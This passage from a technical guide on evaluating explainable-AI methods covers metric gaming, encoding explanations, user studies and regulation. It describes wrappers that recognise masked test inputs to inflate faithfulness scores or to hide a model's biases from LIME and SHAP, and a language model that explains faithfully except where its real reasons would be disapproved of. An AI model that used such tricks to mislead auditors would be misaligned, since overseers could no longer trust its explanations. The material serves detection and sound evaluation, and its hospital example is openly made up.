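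For someone who wants to optimise an explanation method, the evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Write down the claim and choose target metrics that test it. For "the model needs these words", comprehensiveness is a suitable target.
2. Before training, set aside at least two held-out tests. One can be the target metric with a replacement value that training never uses. The other should be of a different kind, such as planted features with a hidden answer key, or the internal check by Zhang and McMillan, which showed that heatmaps optimised for insertion could score well without the channels the network originally relied on.
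3. Set aside inputs as well, and make sure every method gets its score from the same ones. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) warns that a language model could learn to explain itself faithfully except where human annotators would disapprove of its real reasons. The held-out questions should include such cases.
4. Run the best existing methods with reasonable settings, random scores, and a random search that evaluates as many explanations as the optimiser does.
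5. Decide in advance what result on the held-out tests would count as an improvement. If only the target score rises, report a better score and not a better explanation.
6. Use the held-out tests once. If the results lead to changes in the method, those tests have become part of its development, and the next version needs new ones.

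## Detecting scores that rise without better explanations

An optimised score can rise although the explanations are no better than before. Goodhart's law, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes as an adage from economics, predicts this but doesn't specify how the measure fails. An evaluator needs to know that in order to check for it. Apart from choosing favourable settings for the metric, there are at least three ways to get an empty gain:

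- Exploiting odd inputs. The explanation picks features whose removal confuses the model, whether or not the model relied on them.
- Changing the model. The explanations stay the same, but the model responds differently to the masked inputs in the test.
- Signalling the answer. The choice of features gives away the prediction, even if the features themselves are irrelevant to it.

### A wrapper that recognises the test

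Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, combined the first two ways. A review that has lost a tenth of its words, or kept only a tenth, doesn't look like an ordinary review, so a network can learn to recognise it. They built a wrapper around an existing model as follows:

1. Run an explanation method on every training text and mark the top 10% of words.
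2. Make two fragments from each text, one with only the marked words and one without them.
3. Train a second network, the case detector, to distinguish original texts from the two kinds of fragment, and to tell which class the model had predicted. With two classes, this makes five cases.
4. If the detector recognises an original text, return the model's normal output.
5. If it recognises the marked words alone, return a confidence of 1 in the predicted class. If it recognises a text without them, return 0.

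In their example, the model is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Without the marked words, the text is "I this movie. The", and the confidence is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper returns 0 for this fragment, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible when the model starts at 0.7. For the marked words alone, the wrapper raises the confidence from 0.8 to 1, so sufficiency improves from −0.1 to −0.3. (Hsia and colleagues count higher sufficiency as better. All their figures here have the opposite sign, so that lower is better.)

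The table shows their results for a BERT language model on film reviews. The model's F1 score was 92.4 with and without the wrapper.

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, with wrapper | Sufficiency, original model | Sufficiency, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
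| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

With the wrapper, random words scored far better on comprehensiveness than LIME did without it. Predictions and explanations on ordinary reviews barely changed, because the detector recognised 99% of original texts, according to the published version (Hsia et al., 2024).

Some of these figures are doubtful. The row for random words is identical to the one for BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, and doesn't fit the paper's chart of the film-review results. That chart also shows the wrapped model as 100% confident when given only the marked words, in which case sufficiency could not be above zero. But the main finding doesn't depend on these entries. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random words from 0.10 to 0.75, while LIME without the wrapper scored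 0.31.

The new scores are accurate in that the wrapped model does lose confidence when the marked words are removed. But a wrapper can produce this drop for words chosen at random, so the drop is not evidence that the model used those words to make its prediction for the full review.

An evaluator who has both versions of a model can find out where a gain came from by scoring the old explanations on the new model and the new explanations on the old model. For attention weights, the explanations hardly changed, so the first score would be about 0.89 and the second about 0.18, which would attribute the whole gain to the model. An auditor who has only the finished model can't do this, but can fill the gaps in the masked inputs with more natural text. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge in the published version that their detector might fail if masked inputs looked like ordinary ones. The auditor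 should not announce the filling in advance, because a developer who knew about it could train a new detector on it.

Hsia and colleagues warn that, beyond gaming leaderboards, someone could use their approach to promote a fake explanation method that scores well while concealing a model's biases. They cite a wrapper that Slack and colleagues built in 2020, which exploited the same kind of odd input to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP.

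### Explanations that signal the answer

Suppose a system explains its predictions by selecting a full stop from every review it considers positive and a comma from every review it considers negative. A second network could recover each prediction perfectly from the punctuation mark, but a reader would learn nothing about the reasons for it. Hsia and colleagues use this example to illustrate encoding, in which an explanation conveys the prediction instead of evidence for it.

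Selector-and-predictor systems like the one Jacovi and Goldberg examined can develop encoding unintentionally if training rewards accurate predictions from few features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for such a system selects at most one feature. The selector determines the class and encodes it in the position of that feature, which the predictor then decodes. On MNIST digits, the L2X method reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image.

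Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found a case much like the punctuation example. A system of this type correctly classified a beer's appearance as positive, and its entire rationale was a full stop. They describe the example as cherry-picked. In a broader experiment, they trained a selector to pick about 10% of each text without regard to the label, and a predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% training accuracy. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had mostly memorised the training fragments. The experiment shows that high training accuracy is no evidence of a good rationale, but the experiment is only weak evidence of a code.

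They check for a code by training an attacker, a second selector that tries to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and make the predictor call it positive. Many negative reviews also contain some genuine praise, which the attacker can select instead, so someone has to look at what it selected before concluding from a successful attack that there is a code.

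A selector can also leak information to the predictor through the features it leaves out. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a model that predicts ice cream sales, which occur only when the temperature is at least 25°C. Such systems usually replace unselected features with zero. The selector can drop the temperature on all warm days, and the predictor learns to treat the zero as "warm". The predictions stay accurate, but on those days the explanation leaves out the only feature that matters. Ellinson and colleagues instead replace dropped features with random values from the data, which makes it much harder for the predictor to tell which features were dropped. This rules out leakage completely only if the random values fit the features that remain. Their practical version draws each feature independently, but they found no leakage in their experiments.

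### The EVAL-X test

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to catch encoding. They train a separate evaluator network on inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being hidden, so the evaluator can't learn a code from the pattern of hidden features. They then give the evaluator only the features that an explanation selected and measure its accuracy. A large fall from the original accuracy suggests that the selection carried information that the feature values did not. ROAR lacks this protection because it retrains on the masks that the explanation method produced.

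| Method on MNIST | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so L2X's single pixels gave almost no evidence about the digit. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random selections of pixels so that it can't learn to infer the digit from which pixels the selector chooses.

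They also asked two radiologists to rank the explanations of four methods on 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X came first in both the radiologists' ranking and the EVAL-X ranking. The other three methods came in opposite orders in the two rankings, but their EVAL-X accuracies were all between 51.7% and 54.0% on 300 images, so the differences could easily be chance. The comparison supports using EVAL-X to detect bad failures, but not to rank methods with similar scores.

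Hsia and colleagues then showed how to pass EVAL-X with explanations that take only the predicted class from the model. Their first method lists the words in a film review that are most typical of that class in the training data. They counted a fall in accuracy of more than 10% as detection. The model's own accuracy on the film reviews was 92.5%.

| Words in the explanation | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
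|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The test detected the shortest explanations but missed the longer ones. The result for ten-word explanations was close to the cut-off and varied by about five percentage points between evaluators trained from different random seeds.

Their second method searches the review for a word that makes the evaluator give the predicted class. Anyone with access to the evaluator can pass this way with one word. Keeping the evaluator secret helps only partly, because a developer can train substitutes on the same data. With four substitutes and 50 words, the explanations scored 83.0%, just enough to pass.

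The first method is a much milder form of encoding than selecting a comma. A word typical of positive reviews is some evidence that a review is positive, so it is reasonable for EVAL-X to give it some credit. But the method selects the word based on the model's prediction. For a review that calls a film both "superb" and "dull", it would list whichever word agreed with the prediction, even if the model had used neither. EVAL-X is therefore better at detecting arbitrary codes than at detecting selective quotation.

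### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cover both cases with one definition. Let v be a set of features, a their values, y the label, and E_v a yes/no variable that records whether the method selected exactly v. The method encodes if, for some of the explanations it produces,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

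This means that someone who already knows the features' values can learn more about the label from the fact that the method selected them. For example, most reviews contain a comma, so a reader learns almost nothing about the verdict from finding one, but can infer the verdict from the fact that the system selected it.

Their smallest example has three independent coin flips, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label matches a in 90% of cases, and if c is 0, it matches b in 90% of cases. One explanation method selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never selects c. It encodes, because its choice between a and b reveals the value of c. ROAR gives it the best possible score, since removing the selected feature leaves nothing that helps to predict the label.

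Puli and colleagues call an evaluation a weak detector if no encoding explanation can get the best score, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores above every encoding one. They prove that EVAL-X is only a weak detector. Their proposed strong detector, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\big]$$

EVAL-X is here the average log-probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label. The second term measures how much the selection reveals about the label beyond the feature values, and α sets the size of the penalty. Puli and colleagues use α = 20 in their experiments, which gives these scores for the coin flips (higher is better):

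| Explanation | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Whichever of a and b matters, without c | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |

If an explanation may contain only one feature, the explanation in the first row is not allowed, and EVAL-X prefers the encoding explanation. Such limits are common because people want short explanations. REAL-X's inventors designed it to avoid encoding, but when Puli and colleagues restricted it to one part of an image, it also left out the part that determined where to look.

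With two equally common classes, an explanation that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69 on STRIPE-X, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. Puli and colleagues applied this threshold to explanations from Llama 3, a language model. They asked it to classify reviews and list all the words it had relied on. Each review had the form "My day was … and the movie was …", followed by a sentence that either left the two adjectives in place or told the reader to swap them. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the correct adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its explanations scored −2.78, below the −0.69 threshold.

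STRIPE-X's penalty has to be estimated, and multiplying it by 20 also multiplies the error. An estimate of 0.005 instead of zero would push the score for "always a" below −0.69 and make it look like encoding. STRIPE-X is also more useful for flagging encoding than for measuring quality, and its ranking is unsuitable for choosing an explanation. By the definition of strong detection, a method that always names the same irrelevant feature must score above Llama's explanations, which at least name the right adjective.

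### Why optimising a metric can work in one study and fail in another

Hsia and colleagues conclude that neither the ERASER metrics nor EVAL-X is suitable as a benchmark. They accept that no metric captures everything people care about, but they expect work to raise a benchmark score to bring real progress, as lowering the error rate on ImageNet did for computer vision. Comprehensiveness fails this standard if an entrant can get a high score with random words. They don't regard working to raise a score as cheating if entrants follow the rules, since benchmarks are meant to encourage it.

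Zhou and Shah seem to have found the opposite, because their beam search raised the same two metrics without obvious harm to the explanations. Both results can hold because the studies changed different things. Zhou and Shah kept the model fixed and searched for a better ranking of the words, so the score could rise only if the search found words that the model responded to more strongly. Hsia and colleagues kept the explanations and changed the model's responses. Comprehensiveness is therefore much safer for comparing explanations of one fixed model than for comparing systems whose developers control both the model and the explanations. A benchmark can supply the models itself so that developers can't change them.

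Holding the model fixed doesn't prevent encoding, however. The explanations that passed EVAL-X left the film-review model unchanged. Zhou and Shah's search might also encode, although they didn't test for it. One of the encoding methods that Puli and colleagues study selects the single feature that, on its own, gives the predicted class the highest probability. A search for the best sufficiency score does nearly the same when it may keep only one word. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explanations computed for the predicted class can make that class look more probable than the full input does, by omitting features that count against it. Sufficiency then falls below zero, which is an excellent score on that metric.

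Scores for written explanations can also rise without the explanations getting better. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* warns that a language model trained on faithfulness metrics could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, or to list words without elaborating on them. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), the score measures whether a classifier can predict a verifier's judgement from the language model's internal representation of its rationale. On programming tasks, this score was nearly perfect even though the written explanations were unusable.

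### Warning signs and checks

| Warning sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises but the explanations hardly change | The model responds differently to masked inputs | Score the old explanations on the new model, and the new ones on the old model |
| Random selections also score well | The model reacts to any gap in the input | Compare with random selections on the original model |
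| The gain depends on one replacement value | The explanation exploits odd inputs | Repeat the test with a replacement the developer didn't know about |
| Punctuation, background pixels or a single feature predict the answer almost perfectly | The selection is a code | Run EVAL-X, or train an attacker and inspect what it selects |
| The selection changes when someone edits words outside it | The explanation hides something that guided the selection | Test whether the edited words also affect the prediction; estimate STRIPE-X |
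| The selected words give more confidence than the full text | The explanation omits evidence against the verdict | Delete the other words one at a time and see whether confidence rises |
| The score comes from the model's internal state | The written text may be useless | Test the text that users will read |

Each of these signs can be a false alarm. The fifth can appear when an edit really changes which words matter, so the evaluator has to check whether the explanation left out something the reader needed. An explanation that claims to list only supporting words should omit evidence against the verdict, so the sixth sign is a problem only if readers take the list as complete. Swapping models and explanations, as in the first row, is the least ambiguous check, and it requires no new training if the developer has kept the old model.

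## Testing explanations with users and deciding whether to accept a method

An explanation can pass every check described so far and still not help the person who reads it. A complete list of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful, as Colin, Fel and colleagues point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), but nobody could use it to predict the network's next answer. To show that an explanation helps, an evaluator must have people do a task with it and compare their results with those of other people who do the same task without it.

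### Three kinds of task

In the most common task, participants study some inputs together with the model's outputs and explanations, then predict the model's outputs for new inputs. Colin and colleagues hide the explanations for the new inputs. If participants could see them, an explanation that merely signalled the answer, like the full stop and comma in the previous section, would get a perfect score.

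Asking people to predict a model's output costs little to run, but it can be a poor substitute for testing them on real work. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, by Liao, Zhang and colleagues, cites a 2020 study which found that success at this task is a poor indicator of success in real tasks. A doctor who uses a diagnostic model, for example, mainly needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, and could predict all of its answers without knowing which ones to overrule.

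In the second kind of task, participants look for a fault that the researchers planted in a model. This suits explanations meant for debugging, but some of the models must be free of faults. Otherwise, a participant who reports a fault every time will get a perfect score.

The third kind is the decision that the model is supposed to support, such as a diagnosis. The choice of comparison matters most here, because people who see a prediction and an explanation often do better than people who see neither, but the prediction alone may account for the difference. The right comparison is with people who see only the prediction.

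All three designs benefit from a placebo condition, in which participants see something that looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model. Comparing the real explanation with the placebo shows whether its content helped participants or whether they only needed something to look at.

### Heatmaps and predicting the model

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online for the first kind of task. They measured how useful an explanation method is by

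$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{participant predicts the model correctly after } K \text{ examples with explanations})}{P(\text{the same after training without explanations})}$$

and combined the values from three sessions, so a score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. There were about 30 participants for each explanation method in each of three scenarios. In the first, the model told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to classify. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. The placebo was a map of visually striking areas, computed without the model.

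| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Heatmaps clearly helped people learn the rule of the biased husky model. In the last session, participants who trained with Grad-CAM predicted the model's output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who trained without explanations. On the ImageNet photographs, no method helped, and Grad-CAM had the lowest score. Colin and colleagues name SmoothGrad as the most useful method overall, although Grad-CAM has a slightly higher average in the table (1.11 against 1.09). We do not recommend either one in general, because the scenario makes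 more difference than the method.

The study also reports that none of its faithfulness metrics predicted when a method would be useful. Measures of the heatmaps' visual complexity predicted failures better. With only six methods and three scenarios, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship between faithfulness and usefulness, but its results are still a reason not to choose a method for human use by its deletion score.

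### Heatmaps and judging whether the model is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested decisions instead of predictions. They showed 320 lay participants a photograph, the label a classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The heatmap came from Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation, or a network that finds the most prominent object without access to the classifier, so that its heatmaps are a kind of placebo. A third of the photographs contained small alterations designed to fool the classifier.

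| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM, which passes the parameter randomisation test, made almost no difference on either dataset. Extremal perturbation and the similar images made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. Heatmaps do better if one leaves out the altered photographs and weights the rest by how often each type occurs in practice. On ImageNet, participants with heatmaps then reached up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% with only the confidence score and 80.8% for a simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence. But the prominent-object map also beat the simple rule by roughly six points or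 more, so the benefit may not come from what the heatmaps show about the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared human accuracy with three localisation scores, including the pointing game. For photographs the classifier had labelled correctly, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. How closely a heatmap matches the object's location therefore barely predicts whether people will make the right decision with it.

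These are single experiments, but the pooled evidence on decisions is similar. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 papers. Effects are in standard deviations of task performance.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
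| Prediction and explanation, against prediction only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | p = 0.38 |
| The same, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | p < 0.01 |

An effect of 0.09 means that the average person with an explanation does better than about 54% of people who see only the prediction, where 50% would mean no effect. The better studies found even smaller effects. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it was an attribution, an example or a counterfactual (a change to the input that would alter the prediction).

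Haag left out studies that asked people to predict the model's output, so the result does not conflict with the husky experiment. The result suggests that adding an explanation to a prediction seldom improves decisions much, but an explanation may still help someone discover that a model follows a bad rule.

### Persuasion without understanding

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the classifier was always wrong on the altered dog photographs, and participants did best on these when they saw only the confidence score. Adding a heatmap or similar images tended to make them agree with the classifier. A heatmap that covers a dog's body looks reasonable whatever breed the classifier names, so a lay participant cannot tell from it that the breed is wrong.

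Sokol and Vogt warn that an explanation can convince users that they understand a model when they do not. They trace this concern to a 1978 experiment in which people at a photocopier let a stranger with a few pages go ahead of them almost as readily for an empty reason (the stranger had to make copies) as for a real one. A convincing but incorrect explanation is therefore more dangerous than a correct but useless one.

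Asking participants whether an explanation is clear, or whether they trust the model, cannot show whether the explanation leads them to accept the model's errors. An evaluator has to measure what people do and report the cases where the model is wrong separately. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and an explanation makes people accept all of the model's outputs. Their overall accuracy could rise to 90%, which looks like a success, even though they catch none of the errors.

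### How few papers test with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They read these and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

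The true share is probably higher, because the search left out the phrase "user study", a very common name for such experiments, and missed papers that mentioned participants only in the main text. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies. Even if all 607 had been among the 18,254, the share would be only 3.3%, so it seems safe to conclude that such tests are rare.

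Many of the existing studies are also weak. Pičulin and colleagues found that most had no comparison condition or placebo explanations and did not resemble real use. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 omitted the number of participants. In many, participants only said whether they found the explanation explainable, or chose between it and an obviously bad one, and a persuasive explanation would pass both tests.

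### Proposals for sounder studies

Sokol and Vogt propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately before testing the whole, as software engineers do. These parts include the algorithm that extracts information from the model, which needs to be checked for correctness, and the presentation of that information, which needs to be tested with users. If a combined test of a heatmap fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the heatmap was wrong or people misread it. Under this proposal, a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation would need no new user study.

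Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein, in *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*, report that papers proposing algorithms for explaining recommendations mostly stop at the algorithm's raw output, while papers with user studies often show people explanations that the researchers made up. As a result, nobody knows whether people would benefit from what the algorithms actually produce. They add that there are too many ways of presenting an explanation to test all of them with users.

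Separate testing makes failures easier to locate, but we doubt that it can replace a test of the whole system. Sokol and Vogt themselves say that results with users often don't carry over to another context. For example, Grad-CAM heatmaps helped people predict the husky model's outputs but didn't help them on the ImageNet photographs. The proposal also relies on formal checks of the algorithm, which have the problems described in earlier sections. No experiment has yet compared it with ordinary end-to-end testing.

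A second proposal is to reuse study designs, so that results from different groups become comparable. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on Dagstuhl Seminar 25142, where researchers drafted three such designs in the spring of 2025:

- Improving a medical model. Experts correct a tumour classifier's labels on 20 images, three of which it gets wrong. Some see explanations and some do not. The researchers then retrain the model on the corrections and check whether it has improved.
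- Auditing a hiring model for fairness. Applicants, managers and watchdogs each judge the system with different displays of its explanations.
- Choosing a patient for an intensive-care bed. Nurses choose first on their own, then see the model's ranking, with or without an explanation, and choose again. The model is right in 80% of cases.

The intensive-care design is the best of the three at detecting persuasion, because it records who abandons a correct choice to follow a wrong recommendation. The medical design has too few errors to measure this well. Each participant sees only three, so catching one more or one fewer changes that person's detection rate by 33 percentage points, and the study would need many experts. All three designs are outlines without results, and the hiring design is incomplete. For audits, the seminar also lists the auditor's self-reported trust among the most important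 measures. We would leave it out of any acceptance rule, because a misleading explanation can raise it.

Replacing human participants with a language model would make studies much cheaper. Kim and colleagues did this in their 2026 benchmark based on the game Crafter, where a language model uses each explanation to predict what a player will do. They acknowledge that they did not test with people whether explanations with higher scores help human readers more. The evaluator came from the same family as the model that wrote the explanations, and a smaller evaluator gave lower scores, though it ranked the same method first.

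A simulated user may also have general knowledge about the data that inflates an explanation's score. On three familiar tabular datasets, explanations by a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5. Those by a system that tested its claims on the classifier scored 0.70. When Kim and colleagues removed the classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the first score fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures), while the second was 0.71. Part of the 0.74 had evidently come from general knowledge about the data. Sokol and Vogt doubt that simulated users can capture the variety of real situations at all. For now, simulated users seem useful for discarding bad explanations early, but not for deciding that an explanation is good enough for people.

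### What law and official standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately (Article 13). The instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Seth and Sankarapu read Article 13 as requiring the systems themselves to be interpretable, which is more demanding than what the article says. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

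The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The principles are that a system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only within the limits it was designed for. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification from 2025, gives guidance on which approaches to explanation suit which people and purposes.

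As far as we know, none of these documents sets a numerical pass mark for explanations. Like the US rules on adverse action notices, they describe what an explanation should achieve but not how to measure it. A faithfulness score alone is therefore not enough for a developer to show compliance or, if the score is low, for an auditor to reject a method.

Seth and Sankarapu want common metrics to fill this gap. Their case is reasonable, because a regulator can't compare two submissions that use different metrics and settings. They ask for metrics that resist manipulation, take human judgement into account and fit a particular sector, such as healthcare or finance. They have an interest in the question, since Sankarapu is an author of an explanation method that they name as one of the few suited to models that combine text and images.

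Regulators risk writing a metric into a rule before anyone has validated it. If a rule required a comprehensiveness of at least 0.5, a wrapper like the one Hsia and colleagues built could let random words pass while LIME's explanations of the unmodified model failed. The rule would then give developers a reason to build the wrapper, and replacing the metric would require changing the rule.

We think it is safer to standardise the procedure than the score. A rule could require a stated use, tests on both sound models and models with known faults, a comparison with people who see no explanation, and a full record of the settings. An Evaluation Card would be a start on that record. The pass mark would depend on the use. Some requirements cannot be checked by any such test. Stumpf and colleagues note that explanations of a model cannot show whether the wider decision process was fair, or whether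 the people affected received enough information about it.

### One acceptance decision from start to finish

Suppose a hospital is developing several versions of a chest X-ray classifier and wants a heatmap method to help staff find versions that rely on something other than the patient's body. Developers must retrain any version that a reviewer flags. The study results below are made up.

The heatmap has to show which parts of the image the model's output depends on, whether or not those parts show signs of disease. The hospital should therefore not use a localisation score that rewards heatmaps for staying inside the lungs, because the method is supposed to reveal when the output depends on areas outside them.

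The hospital trains 24 test classifiers on its own images. Six rely on a visible tag in the corner and six on a faint blur. The other 12 are controls, whose training images contain the same tags and blurs, but unrelated to the diagnosis. To confirm which classifiers rely on the tag or blur, the hospital adds each to clean images and counts how many predictions switch, using the same thresholds as Adebayo and colleagues.

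When somebody already suspects a tag, this check can settle the question without a heatmap. The method is useful only if it reveals faults that nobody suspected, so the reviewers must not know which faults to expect.

Before recruiting anyone, the hospital runs a technical screen. It first checks whether the heatmaps put clearly more importance on the tag when the model uses it than when it does not. If they highlight the tag equally in both cases, as several methods did on dog photographs, the hospital rejects the method. It also runs a deletion test with two different replacement values. If the highlighted regions do no better than random regions of the same size and shape under either replacement, the hospital has another reason to reject the method.

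**The study and the rule.** Sixty members of the staff who would do the real reviews each judge all 24 models, using ten X-rays per model. A third see only the images and predictions, a third also see the output of an edge detector as a placebo, and a third see the heatmaps. The hospital writes down in advance that it will accept the method only if reviewers with heatmaps

1. flag at least 80% of the models with each type of fault,
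2. flag no more than 20% of the controls, and
3. separate faulty models from controls better than both other groups, with a 95% interval for each difference that excludes zero.

These figures are judgements about costs. A missed fault could harm patients, and a false alarm costs a round of retraining.

| Models flagged as faulty | Images and predictions only | With edge detector | With heatmaps |
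|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the tag | 40% | 45% | 90% |
| Rely on the blur | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Controls | 20% | 30% | 45% |

The hospital rejects the method for this use. The method fails the first condition because reviewers missed most of the models that rely on the blur, and the second because they flagged 45% of the sound models. If the hospital had tested only the tag models, it would have seen detection rise from 40% to 90% and accepted the method.

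The false alarms are too frequent to be explained by sampling chance. If the share of reviewers who flagged a control model had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across the 12 controls, the 95% interval for the average share would run from about 35% to 55%, well above the 20% limit. The false alarms would also make the method nearly useless in practice. If 10 of every 100 real models at the hospital relied on a tag and the other 90 were sound, reviewers would flag 9 of the faulty models and about 40 of the sound ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct.

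If reviewers had flagged only 15% of the controls, the hospital might have considered using the method only to find visible tags and similar objects. It would have had to confirm on new models that the method works for this purpose, because it would have chosen that use after seeing the results. It would also have had to state in the instructions that an unremarkable heatmap does not rule out other faults.

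A method that met all three conditions would go on to a trial like the medical design from Dagstuhl. Experts would correct real versions of the classifier with and without heatmaps, and the hospital would compare the retrained models on images from other hospitals, where a shortcut such as a local tag no longer works. If the versions corrected with heatmaps did no better, the hospital would reject the method even though it had passed every earlier stage. If they did better, the hospital would accept the method only for this type of network, these images and these reviewers, and would test it again if any of them changed.
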